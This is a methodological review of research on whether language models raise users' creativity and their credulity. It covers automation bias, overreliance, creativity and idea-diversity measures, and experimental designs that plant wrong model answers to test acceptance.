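# Whether language models make their users both more creative and more credulous, and how to measure it

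## What the claim means and what would show it

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that generate text in reply to written instructions. Studies in psychology, management and computer science have repeatedly found that people who develop ideas with a model often produce ideas that others rate as more creative, and that people who ask a model questions often accept its wrong answers. Together these results suggest that language models make their users both more creative and more credulous. Testing that claim requires care because researchers use several of its words in more than one sense.

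For example, a product manager at a kitchenware company might ask a model one morning for product ideas for older cooks. She rejects most of them and develops one, a storage jar that people with arthritis can open by pressing with a forearm. Her colleagues rate it the best proposal of the quarter. That afternoon she uploads last year's sales table and asks the model where to launch the jar. The model replies that sales grew online and fell in shops, but the table shows the reverse. She has the table open in another window but doesn't look at it, and she puts the launch budget into the website.

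Her morning and her afternoon need different tests. An experimenter can check a reading of the sales table against the table itself, but has no equally definite way to check whether the jar was the idea to pursue. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that excessive deference to a model is harder to detect in creative decisions than in medicine or programming, because creative decisions lack a clear benchmark. A study of both effects therefore needs an open task whose results judges can rate and a closed task whose answer the experimenter knows.

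### The terms

Most creativity researchers use what they call the standard definition, which requires originality and effectiveness. Kim and Runco's *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* describes it as widely accepted. Under this definition, creativity means producing something that people judge both new and useful for its purpose. Neither a jar made of ice, which is new but useless, nor an ordinary screw-top jar, which is useful but old, would qualify. The definition applies to one idea at a time, whereas idea diversity is how much the ideas of a group's members differ from one another. Ten managers could each leave a session with a better idea than they would have had alone, but diversity would be low if all ten ideas were for jars.

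Trust is an attitude, and reliance is a behaviour. The manager trusts the model if she expects its sales summary to be sound before she has seen it, and she relies on the model when she acts on the summary. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that trust and reliance do not rise and fall together, since people also rely on a tool to save time, to reduce their workload or to find out what it can do. The manager may doubt the summary and send it to her director anyway because the meeting starts in five minutes.

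Overreliance means following a model's output when it is wrong, as the manager did with the budget. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole in it, despite knowing enough to act differently. They also count handing a task to the system when that is undesirable. Underreliance means rejecting the model's output when it is right, as the manager would if she dismissed a correct warning about her profit margins. Appropriate reliance means following right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Agreement with a model does not by itself show reliance. If the manager had already misread the table in the same way, the model's reply changed nothing, so a study needs to estimate what people would have answered alone.

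Credulity means believing a source more readily than the evidence available to the believer warrants. It differs from overreliance, which depends on whether the output was wrong. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, quotes a case that shows the difference. A person is right 60% of the time on a task, and an AI system is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and follows the system, which makes one of its rare errors. A researcher who grades by outcome records overreliance. One who grades by strategy, meaning by how well the system could be expected to do, records a sensible decision, and the person was not credulous. Conversely, a manager who has caught the model misreading two tables this week and believes its third reading without a further thought is credulous even if that reading is right.

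This distinction affects how older findings apply to newer models. Experimenters often report a follow rate, the share of outputs that users adopt, separately for right and wrong outputs. The follow rate for wrong outputs measures how users behave, but how often users see wrong outputs depends on the model and changes with each release. As models become more accurate, following them without checking becomes better justified, so the same follow rate becomes weaker evidence of credulity.

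Uncritical acceptance means adopting an output without a check that could have revealed an error, even if the output is correct. A manager who pastes in a correct paragraph about competitors' prices without comparing it with the competitors' price lists has accepted it uncritically, though no harm resulted. Scrutiny is any act of checking or challenging an output, whether or not it succeeds.

### Checking, following and believing

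A study can observe whether users checked an output, whether they followed it and whether they believed it. Researchers sometimes measure one of these and write about another, which matters because a user can do one without the others. Suppose the experimenter arranged the wrong reading of the sales table, a technique known as planting an error. The manager could then respond in at least six ways.

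| What the manager does with the wrong reading | Checked | Followed | Believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies it into her plan and takes it to be true | No | Yes | Yes |
| Opens the table, misreads it in the same way and adopts the reading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suspects it is wrong but pastes it in to meet a deadline | No | Yes | No |
| Takes it to be true but leaves it out, because her director dislikes AI-written analysis | No | No | Yes |
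| Compares it with the table and corrects it | Yes | No | No |
| Dismisses it unread because she dislikes AI-written analysis herself | No | No | No |

A study that recorded only the manager's final plan would classify the first three rows as overreliance, although only the manager in the first row accepted the reading uncritically and believed it. It would also give the top score to the manager in the last row, who would have rejected a correct reading just as quickly.

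Each observation has to be measured separately. Final answers show what people followed, but researchers have to ask people what they believed. They should preferably also ask for a confidence rating, so that they can assess calibration, which is how well people's confidence matches how often they are right. Checking is best recorded as it happens, for instance by logging whether the participant opened the table, because people report their own checking inaccurately. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights and then describe how they had made their decisions. The pilots were likely to "remember" confirming cues that had never been there.

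### Automation bias

The research those pilots took part in began long before language models. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias in 1996 for what they had seen in simulated cockpits, where people let an automated aid replace their own search for information. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka distinguished two errors that result. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a commission error, they follow the aid's wrong advice, either without verifying it or despite other information that contradicts it. The manager's budget was a commission error. It would have been an omission error if she had asked for a summary of customer complaints and never heard about a run of cracked lids because the summary left it out.

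One of Skitka's experiments is still a good model for showing such an effect. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to track a target, watch gauges and report waypoints on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Skitka told this half that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. This comparison let Skitka attribute the extra misses to the aid rather than to ordinary inattention. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

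The students with the aid still did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gained about eleven correct responses on the events that the aid handled properly and lost about six on the twelve where it failed. The aid therefore raised performance and produced a new kind of error in the same people, which is roughly what the claim says about language models. The errors did not come from overestimating the aid, since the students guessed that it announced 81% of events and it actually announced 94%.

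Skitka's counts don't show why students made commission errors. A student may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and given the aid more weight. To separate these explanations, Skitka ran further studies with written scenarios that put the aid's reading and the instrument's reading side by side, so that nobody could overlook either. Any experiment in which users follow a model's wrong answer has the same ambiguity.

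The term "automation bias" has since broadened. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a policy brief, uses it for any tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Complacency is a closely related concept. According to a review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. The review reports that it affects both experts and beginners, and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

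### Offloading a task and surrendering a judgement

Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for the strategic transfer of a discrete task to an outside tool, such as arithmetic to a calculator, and it is often sensible. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, contrast it with what they call cognitive surrender, which is adopting an AI system's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. Someone using a calculator still decides what to add up and why, and will usually notice if the total is ten times too large. The manager would have been offloading if she had asked the model to sum the online column. Instead she asked it what the figures meant for the launch, and she had formed no view of her own to compare with its answer.

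Surrender is harder to distinguish from offloading in data than in theory. Shaw and Nave varied a chatbot's accuracy in experiments and took it as the signature of surrender that people's own accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong. But accuracy would also fall if an experimenter secretly broke people's calculators, and those people would just be offloading a task to a tool that had always worked. To call a result surrender, researchers also need to know whether participants tried the problem first, whether the answer was easy to check, and whether they could give a reason for it afterwards. Shaw and Nave allow for mixed routes, such as verifying an answer and then adopting it.

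### The older dispute over gullibility

If people already believe most of what they hear, a language model can't make them much more credulous. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued over whether they do. In 1764 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid described a "Principle of Credulity", a disposition to accept what others tell us, which he paired with a disposition to tell the truth. He held that people are entitled to believe one another, and did not regard this credulity as a failing.

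The psychologist Daniel Gilbert tested a stronger version of the idea. He took from Spinoza the proposal that people believe a statement as soon as they understand it, and that rejecting it takes a further step, which can fail. In one experiment, participants read sentences about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and saw the signal TRUE or FALSE after each one. The experimenters distracted some participants during the signal. These participants later tended to remember false sentences as true, as Gilbert had predicted. In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert and colleagues extended this to decisions about people. Participants received false information about a criminal defendant, and those who had a second task believed it and used it when sentencing the defendant.

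Timothy Levine, who studies deception, reached a related position from experiments on lie detection. Levine writes in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that people believe others unless something triggers suspicion, and that without a trigger it does not occur to them to doubt. Levine considers this a good arrangement, because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time, although it lets liars sometimes succeed. In Levine's first experiment, even participants whom the researchers had made highly suspicious leaned towards believing what they heard.

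On the other side, *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that people constantly monitor what others tell them, mostly at a low level and without noticing. It compares this to walking through a crowd, where we trust strangers not to collide with us but still track where they are going. Vigilance in this sense is the opposite of blind trust but is compatible with trust. The paper also finds a gap in the view that people accept claims by default and examine them only when circumstances call for it. To notice those circumstances, people must already be monitoring for them.

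They also argue that participants in the Hopi experiment had no reason to make an effort, because learning that a Monishna is not a star has no consequences for anyone. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov repeated the procedure in 2005 with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, found a different problem, which was that earlier studies had made participants choose between "true" and "false". They found the same bias towards "true" when they forced that choice, but when they let participants indicate that they were undecided, the participants no longer appeared to believe first and revise later. A study of language model users may likewise create some of the belief it reports if it doesn't let them abstain, meaning decline to answer or say "I don't know".

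Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, went further in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, where he agreed that it is closer to the truth to call people stubborn than easily led. A trusting disposition also doesn't make someone easy to fool. Harkness (2020), reviewing Mercier's work, cites experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trustful participants were also the best at working out whom to trust. A questionnaire about trust in AI is therefore a poor way to measure credulity.

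The case against automatic belief looks stronger, since either of two modest changes to the procedure removed the effect. But this does not show that people are good at catching errors. Levine and Street (2024), in *Lie–truth judgments*, compare truth-default theory with a rival account in which people weigh whatever evidence they have, and conclude that the two predict much of the same behaviour, so a follow rate will not decide between them. The vigilance that Sperber and colleagues describe is also aimed mainly at dishonesty and conflicting interests, and a misread sales table involves neither. Passi and colleagues report that users often take the fluency, length and speed of an answer as signs of its accuracy, so a user can watch for these signs and still miss the error. If Mercier is right about stubbornness, many users will also make the opposite error and reject correct outputs that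 contradict them. An experiment can detect this only if it includes such outputs.

### Three readings of the claim

"Language models make their users more creative and more credulous" can mean that creativity and credulity both increase on average, that existing differences between people grow, or that the creative gain itself makes people less careful. These are separate hypotheses, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

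The simplest form of the claim is that using a model raises both average creativity and average credulity. Testing the creativity half requires randomly assigning people to work with or without a model, and judges who do not know which ideas came from which group. Credulity is harder to compare, as Skitka had already found, because people without an aid cannot follow its bad advice and so have no commission rate. Researchers can instead measure the harm by counting how often people without the model give the same wrong answer on their own. Or they can present the same wrong statement as coming from a colleague or a website, to see whether people are more credulous towards a model than towards other sources. A stronger claim, that using models makes people readier to believe anybody, would need a later test with no model in it. Even if both averages rise, they may rise in different people,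 with some gaining ideas and others accepting errors.

A model widens the differences between people only if the gap between them is larger with the model than without it. To test this, researchers would have to measure everyone's creativity and readiness to accept weak claims beforehand, assign the model at random, and check whether the gap grows more in the group that has it. Finding that some users are more susceptible would not show this. Shaw and Nave report greater surrender among people who trust AI more, have lower fluid intelligence and enjoy effortful thinking less, but some of those people would probably have done worse on the same reasoning problems without a chatbot. The creativity gap could also shrink while the credulity gap grows, if a model helps the weakest writers most and misleads the least careful readers most.

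The causal reading, that the manager skipped the table because the morning had gone so well, is the most interesting and the hardest to establish. A correlation between creative gain and unchecked errors would not establish it, since both could have a common cause. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025) suggest that chatbots' humanlike manner may motivate students and help them learn, but also lead them to trust false content. Their argument draws largely on studies of illustrated teaching materials, voice assistants and self-driving cars, so it remains a hypothesis for chatbots, but the possibility is enough to make the correlation ambiguous.

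An experiment would have to vary the gain directly. All participants would use the same interface for the same length of time, with a random half receiving strong ideas and the rest ordinary ones. Everyone would then get the same sales table with the same planted error, and the software would log who opened the table. If fewer people checked after receiving strong ideas, the gain would have reduced scrutiny. It might not have made them credulous, because good ideas are some evidence of a capable model, and it may be reasonable to check a capable model less. However, Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to generalise a model's successes and failures from one domain to another, so it could well be a mistake to infer from good product ideas that the model reads tables accurately. The experimenter can control for this inference by telling all participants, truthfully,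 how often the model misreads tables. If those who received strong ideas still check less, the inference cannot be the reason.

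## Measuring whether a model makes its users more creative

Suppose the kitchenware company tests whether the model makes its managers more creative. The result will depend on the task it sets, whom it compares the managers with and who judges their work. It will also depend on whether the company scores each manager's ideas, the variety of ideas across the team, or what the managers can do later without the model. Researchers have made these choices differently, which explains some of their apparent disagreement.

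### The task

Most experiments use one of four kinds of task.

| Task | What participants do | How researchers score it |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | List unusual uses for an everyday object, such as trousers as a makeshift flag | Originality and number of ideas |
| Remote associates | Find the word that links three others ("book" links shelf, log and worm) | Right or wrong |
| Story or metaphor | Write a short piece on a set topic | Readers' ratings |
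| Product idea | Propose a product for a given market and price | Ratings by customers or experts |

The alternative uses task and the remote associates task are laboratory tests that psychologists used long before language models existed. They are quick and cheap, but each covers only part of the standard definition of creativity. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2025) told participants in the alternative uses task that their ideas could be silly or impractical, so the scores reflect novelty and not usefulness. In the remote associates task, each item has one right answer. A participant who copies the model's correct answer gets full marks, so the assisted score partly measures how often people follow correct outputs.

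Judges can rate both stories and product ideas for novelty and usefulness, although researchers have to redefine usefulness for fiction. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) counted a story as useful if it suited its intended readers and a publisher might develop it into a book. Product ideas are the closest to commercial work, and a well-known experiment with management consultants used them as its creative task.

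### The comparison group

The basic comparison is with people randomly assigned to work without a model. In an online experiment, the experimenter has to keep that group from using ChatGPT. For *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) recruited 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. Code in the survey page warned participants the first time they switched to another tab or window and ended the session the second time. It ended 24 sessions in the unassisted group, but it could not detect someone using a phone.

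Doshi and Hauser let some writers ask GPT-4 for story ideas and compared everyone who had this access, including those who never used it, with everyone who did not. Of the writers with access, 88.4% asked for ideas. Counting only those writers would have mixed the effect of the ideas with the effect of whatever made the writers want them.

A comparison with the model working alone shows whether the person contributed anything. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier experiments and found no significant difference on average between models alone and unassisted people, although GPT-4 did better than other models. It also mentions recent studies in which adding a person to model-generated content brought no significant gain. If the kitchenware company got that result, it would know that the model produces good ideas, but it wouldn't know that its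 managers do.

Researchers can also compare the model with another kind of help. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT users had more creative ideas than people using an ordinary web search, so access to outside information can't explain the whole benefit.

### The raters

Judges who know which ideas came from people who had AI help may let their opinion of AI affect their ratings, so Doshi and Hauser's 600 evaluators each rated six stories before learning whether the writer had used AI. Outside judges are also necessary because people may not notice their own gain. The evaluators rated the assisted stories higher, but writers with and without AI help did not differ significantly in how they rated their own stories.

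The size of the measured effect can depend on who judges creativity. *How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with 250 employees of a Chinese technology consulting firm in August 2023. A randomly chosen half received ChatGPT accounts for about a week. Supervisors who did not know about the experiment then rated how creative each employee had been that week, and the two groups differed by 1.25 standard deviations. When two outside raters scored the employees' written suggestions for protecting privacy at work, the difference was 0.35 standard deviations for novelty and 0.33 for usefulness.

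These judges were rating different things, so the figures don't contradict each other. But a supervisor who sees a week of faster, tidier work may mistake that for creativity, so the smaller figures are probably the better guide.

Whether a model's ideas seem more creative than people's can also depend on whether judges are asked how novel the ideas are or how likely they would be to buy the product. Terwiesch and colleagues compared GPT-4's ideas for products costing college students $50 or less with ideas that MBA students had produced in 2021. Potential customers put their chance of buying GPT-4's products at 46% to 49%, compared with 40% for the MBA students' products. But they rated GPT-4's ideas less novel, at 36% to 37% on a scale from 0 to 100%, compared with 41% for the MBA students' ideas.

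Some researchers use a model as the judge. Kumar and colleagues scored 9,457 alternative uses with a version of GPT-3 that other researchers had trained on human ratings. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.81 overall, and above 0.88 for the five objects Kumar and colleagues chose. But *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model judges vary substantially across tasks and need checking against human ratings. Researchers should check assisted and unassisted ideas separately, because a scorer that overrates model-like phrasing would make assisted ideas seem more creative even if they weren't.

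### How large the individual gain is

Experiments use different rating scales, so researchers who combine them express each difference in standard deviations. Holzner and colleagues use a measure called Hedges' g:

g = (mean of assisted group − mean of unassisted group) / pooled standard deviation × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9))

N is the total number of participants, and the last factor corrects for small samples' tendency to exaggerate differences. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, supervisors gave the employees with ChatGPT an average of 4.14 out of 5 and the others 3.05, a difference of 1.09 points. The standard deviations were 0.58 and 1.09, which pool to about 0.87, so the difference is 1.25 standard deviations. With 250 people the correction barely changes this figure, but with 20 it would reduce it by about 4%.

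Holzner and colleagues' meta-analysis covers 28 studies with 8,214 participants, but only 12 of the studies, with 2,798 participants, compared assisted with unassisted people. The pooled gain was g = 0.27. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person scored higher than about 61% of unassisted people, compared with 50% if assistance had no effect.

The evidence for this average is fairly weak. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.53, and extends below zero when certain single results are left out. Results also differ between experiments far more than chance would explain. The variation that Holzner and colleagues report implies that the true effect has a standard deviation of about 0.57 across settings, twice the average gain. If the true effects follow a bell curve, assistance lowers creativity in nearly a third of settings.

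The gain seems to depend on the people, the task and the model. It was 0.65 for lay people and about zero for academic and business participants. It was 0.74 for product ideas and 0.05 for creative writing, and 0.59 with GPT-3.5 but only 0.09 with the stronger GPT-4. However, six of the 21 pooled results come from a single paper in which lay people used GPT-3.5 to generate ideas. The analysis therefore can't separate the effect of the model from the effects of the people and the task, and it doesn't show that better models help less.

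In an early, much-cited experiment, Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group had no help, a second could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Evaluators rated the third group's stories 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful than the unassisted group's. For the second group, the gains were 5.4% and 3.7%.

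Before writing, participants took a short test of creative ability in which they listed ten words as different from one another as possible. Low scorers gained most from being able to request five ideas, with increases of 10.7% in novelty and 11.5% in usefulness, while high scorers gained little, so the gap between the two groups nearly closed. *Epitome* (2025), which presents a platform for running such experiments, reports a replication with the same pattern. The second reading of the claim, that models widen existing differences between people, therefore looks wrong for creativity in short fiction.

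Sun and colleagues found a different divide, based on how often employees said they monitored and adjusted their own thinking, for example by keeping track of whether their approach was working. Among employees who did this a lot, ChatGPT clearly increased what the researchers call cognitive job resources, such as useful information and chances to switch between hard and easy tasks. Among those who did it little, the increase was not significant. These resources predicted creativity, and the part of ChatGPT's effect that came through them was 0.23 points on the supervisors' scale for the first group and 0.06 for the second.

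This is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Sun and colleagues did not preregister their plan of analysis, and they measured self-monitoring by questionnaire after the week with ChatGPT. They also did not assign the job resources at random, so more creative employees may have reported having more of them. If the finding holds up, it counts against the idea that creative gains go mainly to careless users.

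The average quality of ideas can also rise without the best ones improving, which matters to a company that will use only one idea. Dong and Yakura gave some writers five metaphors from GPT-4o to use, adapt or ignore. A separate group of 351 evaluators, who did not know that AI was involved, rated the results. Among non-native English speakers, the suggestions raised ratings for novelty and surprise only near the bottom of the range. Among native speakers, the increase was 7.5 points out of 100 near the bottom and 4.5 near the top.

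### Turning text into a diversity score

To measure idea diversity, researchers first use an embedding model, a program that converts each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They treat each list as an arrow and measure the similarity of two texts by the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

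Terwiesch and colleagues illustrate this with three product ideas: an adjustable book holder (A), an adjustable laptop riser (B) and a strap that attaches a water bottle to a backpack (C). Their embeddings have 512 numbers each, but this example uses two invented numbers per idea: A = (0.8, 0.6), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (−0.6, 0.8). All three arrows have length 1, so the cosine for each pair is the product of the first numbers plus the product of the second numbers. The cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for A and B, 0 for A and C, and 0.28 for B and C. Three common formulas turn these values into a score for the whole set.

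| Formula | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of all pairs | (0.96 + 0 + 0.28) / 3 | 0.41 |
| Average similarity of each idea to the midpoint of the others | (0.60 + 0.88 + 0.14) / 3 | 0.54 |
| Average link in the shortest network joining all ideas, where distance is 1 minus similarity | (0.04 + 0.72) / 2 | 0.38 |

A higher score means less diversity in the first two formulas and more in the third. If someone replaced the bottle strap with a second book holder whose arrow matched A, the average similarity of pairs would rise from 0.41 to 0.97, even though all three ideas could still be good.

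The scores can only be compared within a study, because they depend on the formula and the embedding model. The midpoint score also tends to rise with the number of ideas, since averaging cancels out their individual differences, so each group should have the same number of ideas. Researchers also have to decide which text to embed. Terwiesch and colleagues had a model reword all 400 of their ideas to remove differences of style, and 80% to 90% of the diversity gap between GPT-4 and the students remained, so the gap was mostly in the content of the ideas.

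### What happens to diversity

Holzner and colleagues estimate the loss of diversity among assisted people at g = −0.86, about three times the size of the individual gain. If distinctiveness follows a bell curve, the average assisted idea would be less distinctive than about 80% of unassisted ones. The estimate rests on only six results from four studies with 1,017 participants, and one of those studies, a comparison of short stories by people and by 60 models, seems to have had no assisted group. Leaving out the most extreme result reduces the loss to −0.66, which is still substantial. In Doshi and Hauser's study, another of the four, access to one GPT-4 idea made writers' stories more similar by about 11% of the range of similarity scores found among unassisted writers.

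The loss of diversity depends on what the model contributes. Dong and Yakura gave one group of writers suggested metaphors, while another group wrote their own metaphor and received only suggested explanations of it. Among native English speakers, the average similarity of metaphors was 0.421 without AI and 0.457 with suggested metaphors. With suggested explanations it was 0.426, statistically indistinguishable from the figure without AI. But when Dong and Yakura embedded the explanations along with the metaphors, this group's texts had also become more alike, because the writers had kept their own ideas but converged on GPT-4o's way of explaining them.

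In experiments with newer models, the loss of diversity is smaller but still present. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two preregistered trials with GPT-5 mini, in which 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote pitches for a camera. Participants could use the model however they liked, as most people do outside experiments. The model's full drafts were strikingly similar, and many of its stories opened with "I woke up". Participants restored much of the diversity by editing the drafts and asking for changes, but on most measures the assisted texts remained more alike than the unassisted ones.

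Jo and Raghavan also varied what participants were paid for. Participants rewarded for originality produced more diverse texts than those rewarded for technical quality, although only the larger trial showed this clearly. The participants rewarded for originality kept using the model but copied less of its text. Experiments that pay a flat fee may therefore overstate the loss of diversity, because their participants have little reason to go beyond the model's first suggestion.

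The ideas that models produce on their own have become more varied, though not steadily. Terwiesch and colleagues scored the diversity of students' product ideas at 0.77, compared with 0.59 for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and 0.75 for DeepSeek R1 of January 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini, from the same month as R1, scored only 0.50 because so many of its ideas were desk organisers. A mixture of ideas from four companies' models was about as diverse as the students' ideas. In Dong and Yakura's metaphor task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitated each of the writers in turn and reached 75% of the unassisted group's diversity.

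Models stronger than any of these are now in use. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) points out that measuring each new model's effect on people requires new data from people using it, which is slow and expensive to collect. The finding that people converge when a model supplies the ideas has held from GPT-4 to GPT-5 mini, but researchers still have to measure the size of the loss of diversity for the stronger models.

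### Whose creativity the score records

If a manager pastes in the model's best idea and judges rate it highly, the rating measures the model's creativity. Doshi and Hauser found that assisted stories were about 5% more similar to GPT-4's suggestions than unassisted stories were, so some of what the evaluators liked probably came from GPT-4. Comparing Dong and Yakura's two AI groups gives a rough idea of how much. Native speakers' writing gained 4.8 points out of 100 for novelty and surprise when the AI suggested metaphors, and 2.9 points when they had AI help but had to think of the metaphor themselves. Non-native speakers, who made up half the sample, had no significant gain with either kind of help.

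People do not always use a model's suggestions, however. Kumar and colleagues showed some participants seven alternative uses from GPT-4o for each object. The model's ideas averaged 3.25 for originality on a five-point scale, but these participants' own lists averaged nearly half a point less and were no more original than the lists of people without help. Participants either failed to see that the model's ideas were better or preferred to think of their own.

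Detailed records help separate the person's contribution from the model's. Jo and Raghavan saved each participant's text every five seconds and the whole conversation with the model. In the story trial, 91% of assisted participants asked for at least one complete draft, and in the pitch trial, 83% did. The final texts alone would not have shown this or how much people changed the drafts. Even these records don't show when someone takes an idea from the model and puts it in their own words. A study that wants to credit the person should therefore include a set of ideas from the model alone and test people again without the model.

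### Later work without the model

Kumar and colleagues ran such a test in two experiments. In the first, 460 people did three rounds of the alternative uses task. One group received ideas from GPT-4o, another received strategies for finding ideas, and a third had no help. All of them then played the video game Snake for a minute, as a distraction, and did a final round without help. In the second experiment, 640 people followed the same procedure with the remote associates test, and GPT-4o supplied either the answer or hints.

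Participants whom GPT-4o had coached did worse in the final round than those who had never had help. Those given strategies had less original ideas, which were also more alike, and those given hints solved fewer problems, by 10.6 percentage points. Participants who had received ideas or answers instead of coaching did not differ significantly from the unassisted group in either experiment. Kumar and colleagues conclude that assistance may hinder independent creativity, but their results support this only for coaching. They note that even this effect may reflect fatigue, because the coached participants had more to read.

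Another recent experiment found no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants diagnosed the cause of a problem, some of them with an AI assistant, and then answered questions about it unaided. The assisted group kept some of its advantage, and less educated participants in that group kept a modest one. The researchers avoid the word "learning" because the questions concerned the problem participants had just worked on. The task was also not creative.

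In both studies the unaided test came within minutes of the assisted work, so neither can show whether months of use change what people can do alone. Sun and colleagues' experiment lasted longer, but it measured creativity while employees still had their accounts. To detect a lasting change, researchers would have to test people without a model, assign access at random for several months, and then test everyone again unaided, on new problems and after a break. They would also need to track the comparison group's use of language models, since few office workers now go months without one.

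### Polish and promise

Judges might mistake a language model's fluent writing for a good idea. Terwiesch and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 rewrite the students' 200 product ideas in its own style. Customers' stated chance of buying rose by only 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 2.3 points. GPT-4's own ideas had scored 6 to 9 points higher than the students', so style explains little of that difference. But the students were MBA candidates trained in pitching, and rewriting might do more for people who write less well.

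Judges can also overrate an idea because nobody has tried it yet. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 recruited researchers a proposal for a study of language models. Human experts had written 19 of the proposals, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the proposal and wrote a short paper on the results. Expert reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, then rated the papers on the same ten-point scales that reviewers had used for the proposals.

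| | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, and the model's lead disappeared. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work. Reviewers of the papers could see whether it had, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that the first reviewers had overlooked. Six of the model's proposals had appealed to reviewers partly because they included a plan to recruit people to evaluate the results. The researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusion.

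When Si and colleagues counted each idea once, the final difference between the human and model ideas was not significant on any measure, so the study does not establish that the model's ideas turned out worse. Human ideas scored higher on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, but several reviews of one paper are not independent evidence. The same problem arises whenever several judges rate each story or product.

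This experiment also did not include anyone working with a model. Such a person may throw out the impractical suggestions, as the manager did before she settled on the jar. But her colleagues rated the jar from a description, as the first reviewers had rated the proposals. The company could learn more by randomly choosing some assisted and some unassisted ideas, building a prototype of each, and asking people with arthritis to open the jars.

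## Testing acceptance with answers known to be wrong

The manager's afternoon work is easier to test than her morning work, because an experimenter can plant an error in the model's reading of the sales table. Without a planted error, her agreement with the model would reveal very little. Suppose a model gives two employees the same 100 answers, of which 95 are right. One checks every answer and adopts only the 95 right ones, while the other adopts all 100 without checking. Their agreement rates, 95% and 100%, are close, and they differ only on the five wrong answers. A company that doesn't know which five are wrong therefore can't tell which employee was careful.

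### Producing the wrong answers

Experimenters can make a live chatbot give wrong answers by adding instructions that participants don't see. Shaw and Nave did this with GPT-4o. It replied normally unless participants asked about the question on their screen, in which case it gave either the right answer or a particular wrong one, with a short explanation. This keeps the conversation natural while the experimenter controls the error. But the model may argue badly for a falsehood. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had models argue for an assigned answer in chats of up to five minutes, and some wrong positions proved hard to defend coherently. Researchers who use hidden instructions should therefore read the transcripts and count how often the model gave the intended answer.

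Answers recorded in advance avoid this problem. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) drew its advice at random from a fixed set of outputs by the model Step 3.5 Flash. Researchers can inspect every answer beforehand, and another laboratory can reuse the same text after the model is retired. But participants can't ask follow-up questions, which may matter a good deal. Jones and colleagues found conversations substantially more persuasive than a statement that the correct answer was A, though the statement gave no reasons, which may account for part of the difference.

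A researcher can also pick questions that a model gets wrong by itself, since these are the kind of errors users meet in practice. However, a question that a good model gets wrong will often be too hard for the participants too, so they can't catch the error. Each new model also gets fewer of these questions wrong, which leaves fewer to choose from.

The experimenter can imitate office work by placing one false statement in a long, otherwise accurate text, such as a wrong growth rate in a two-page market summary. A participant who forwards the summary may not have read that sentence, so the experimenter should also ask participants to make a decision that depends on the false figure, or log mouse and keyboard activity to see whether they paused at it.

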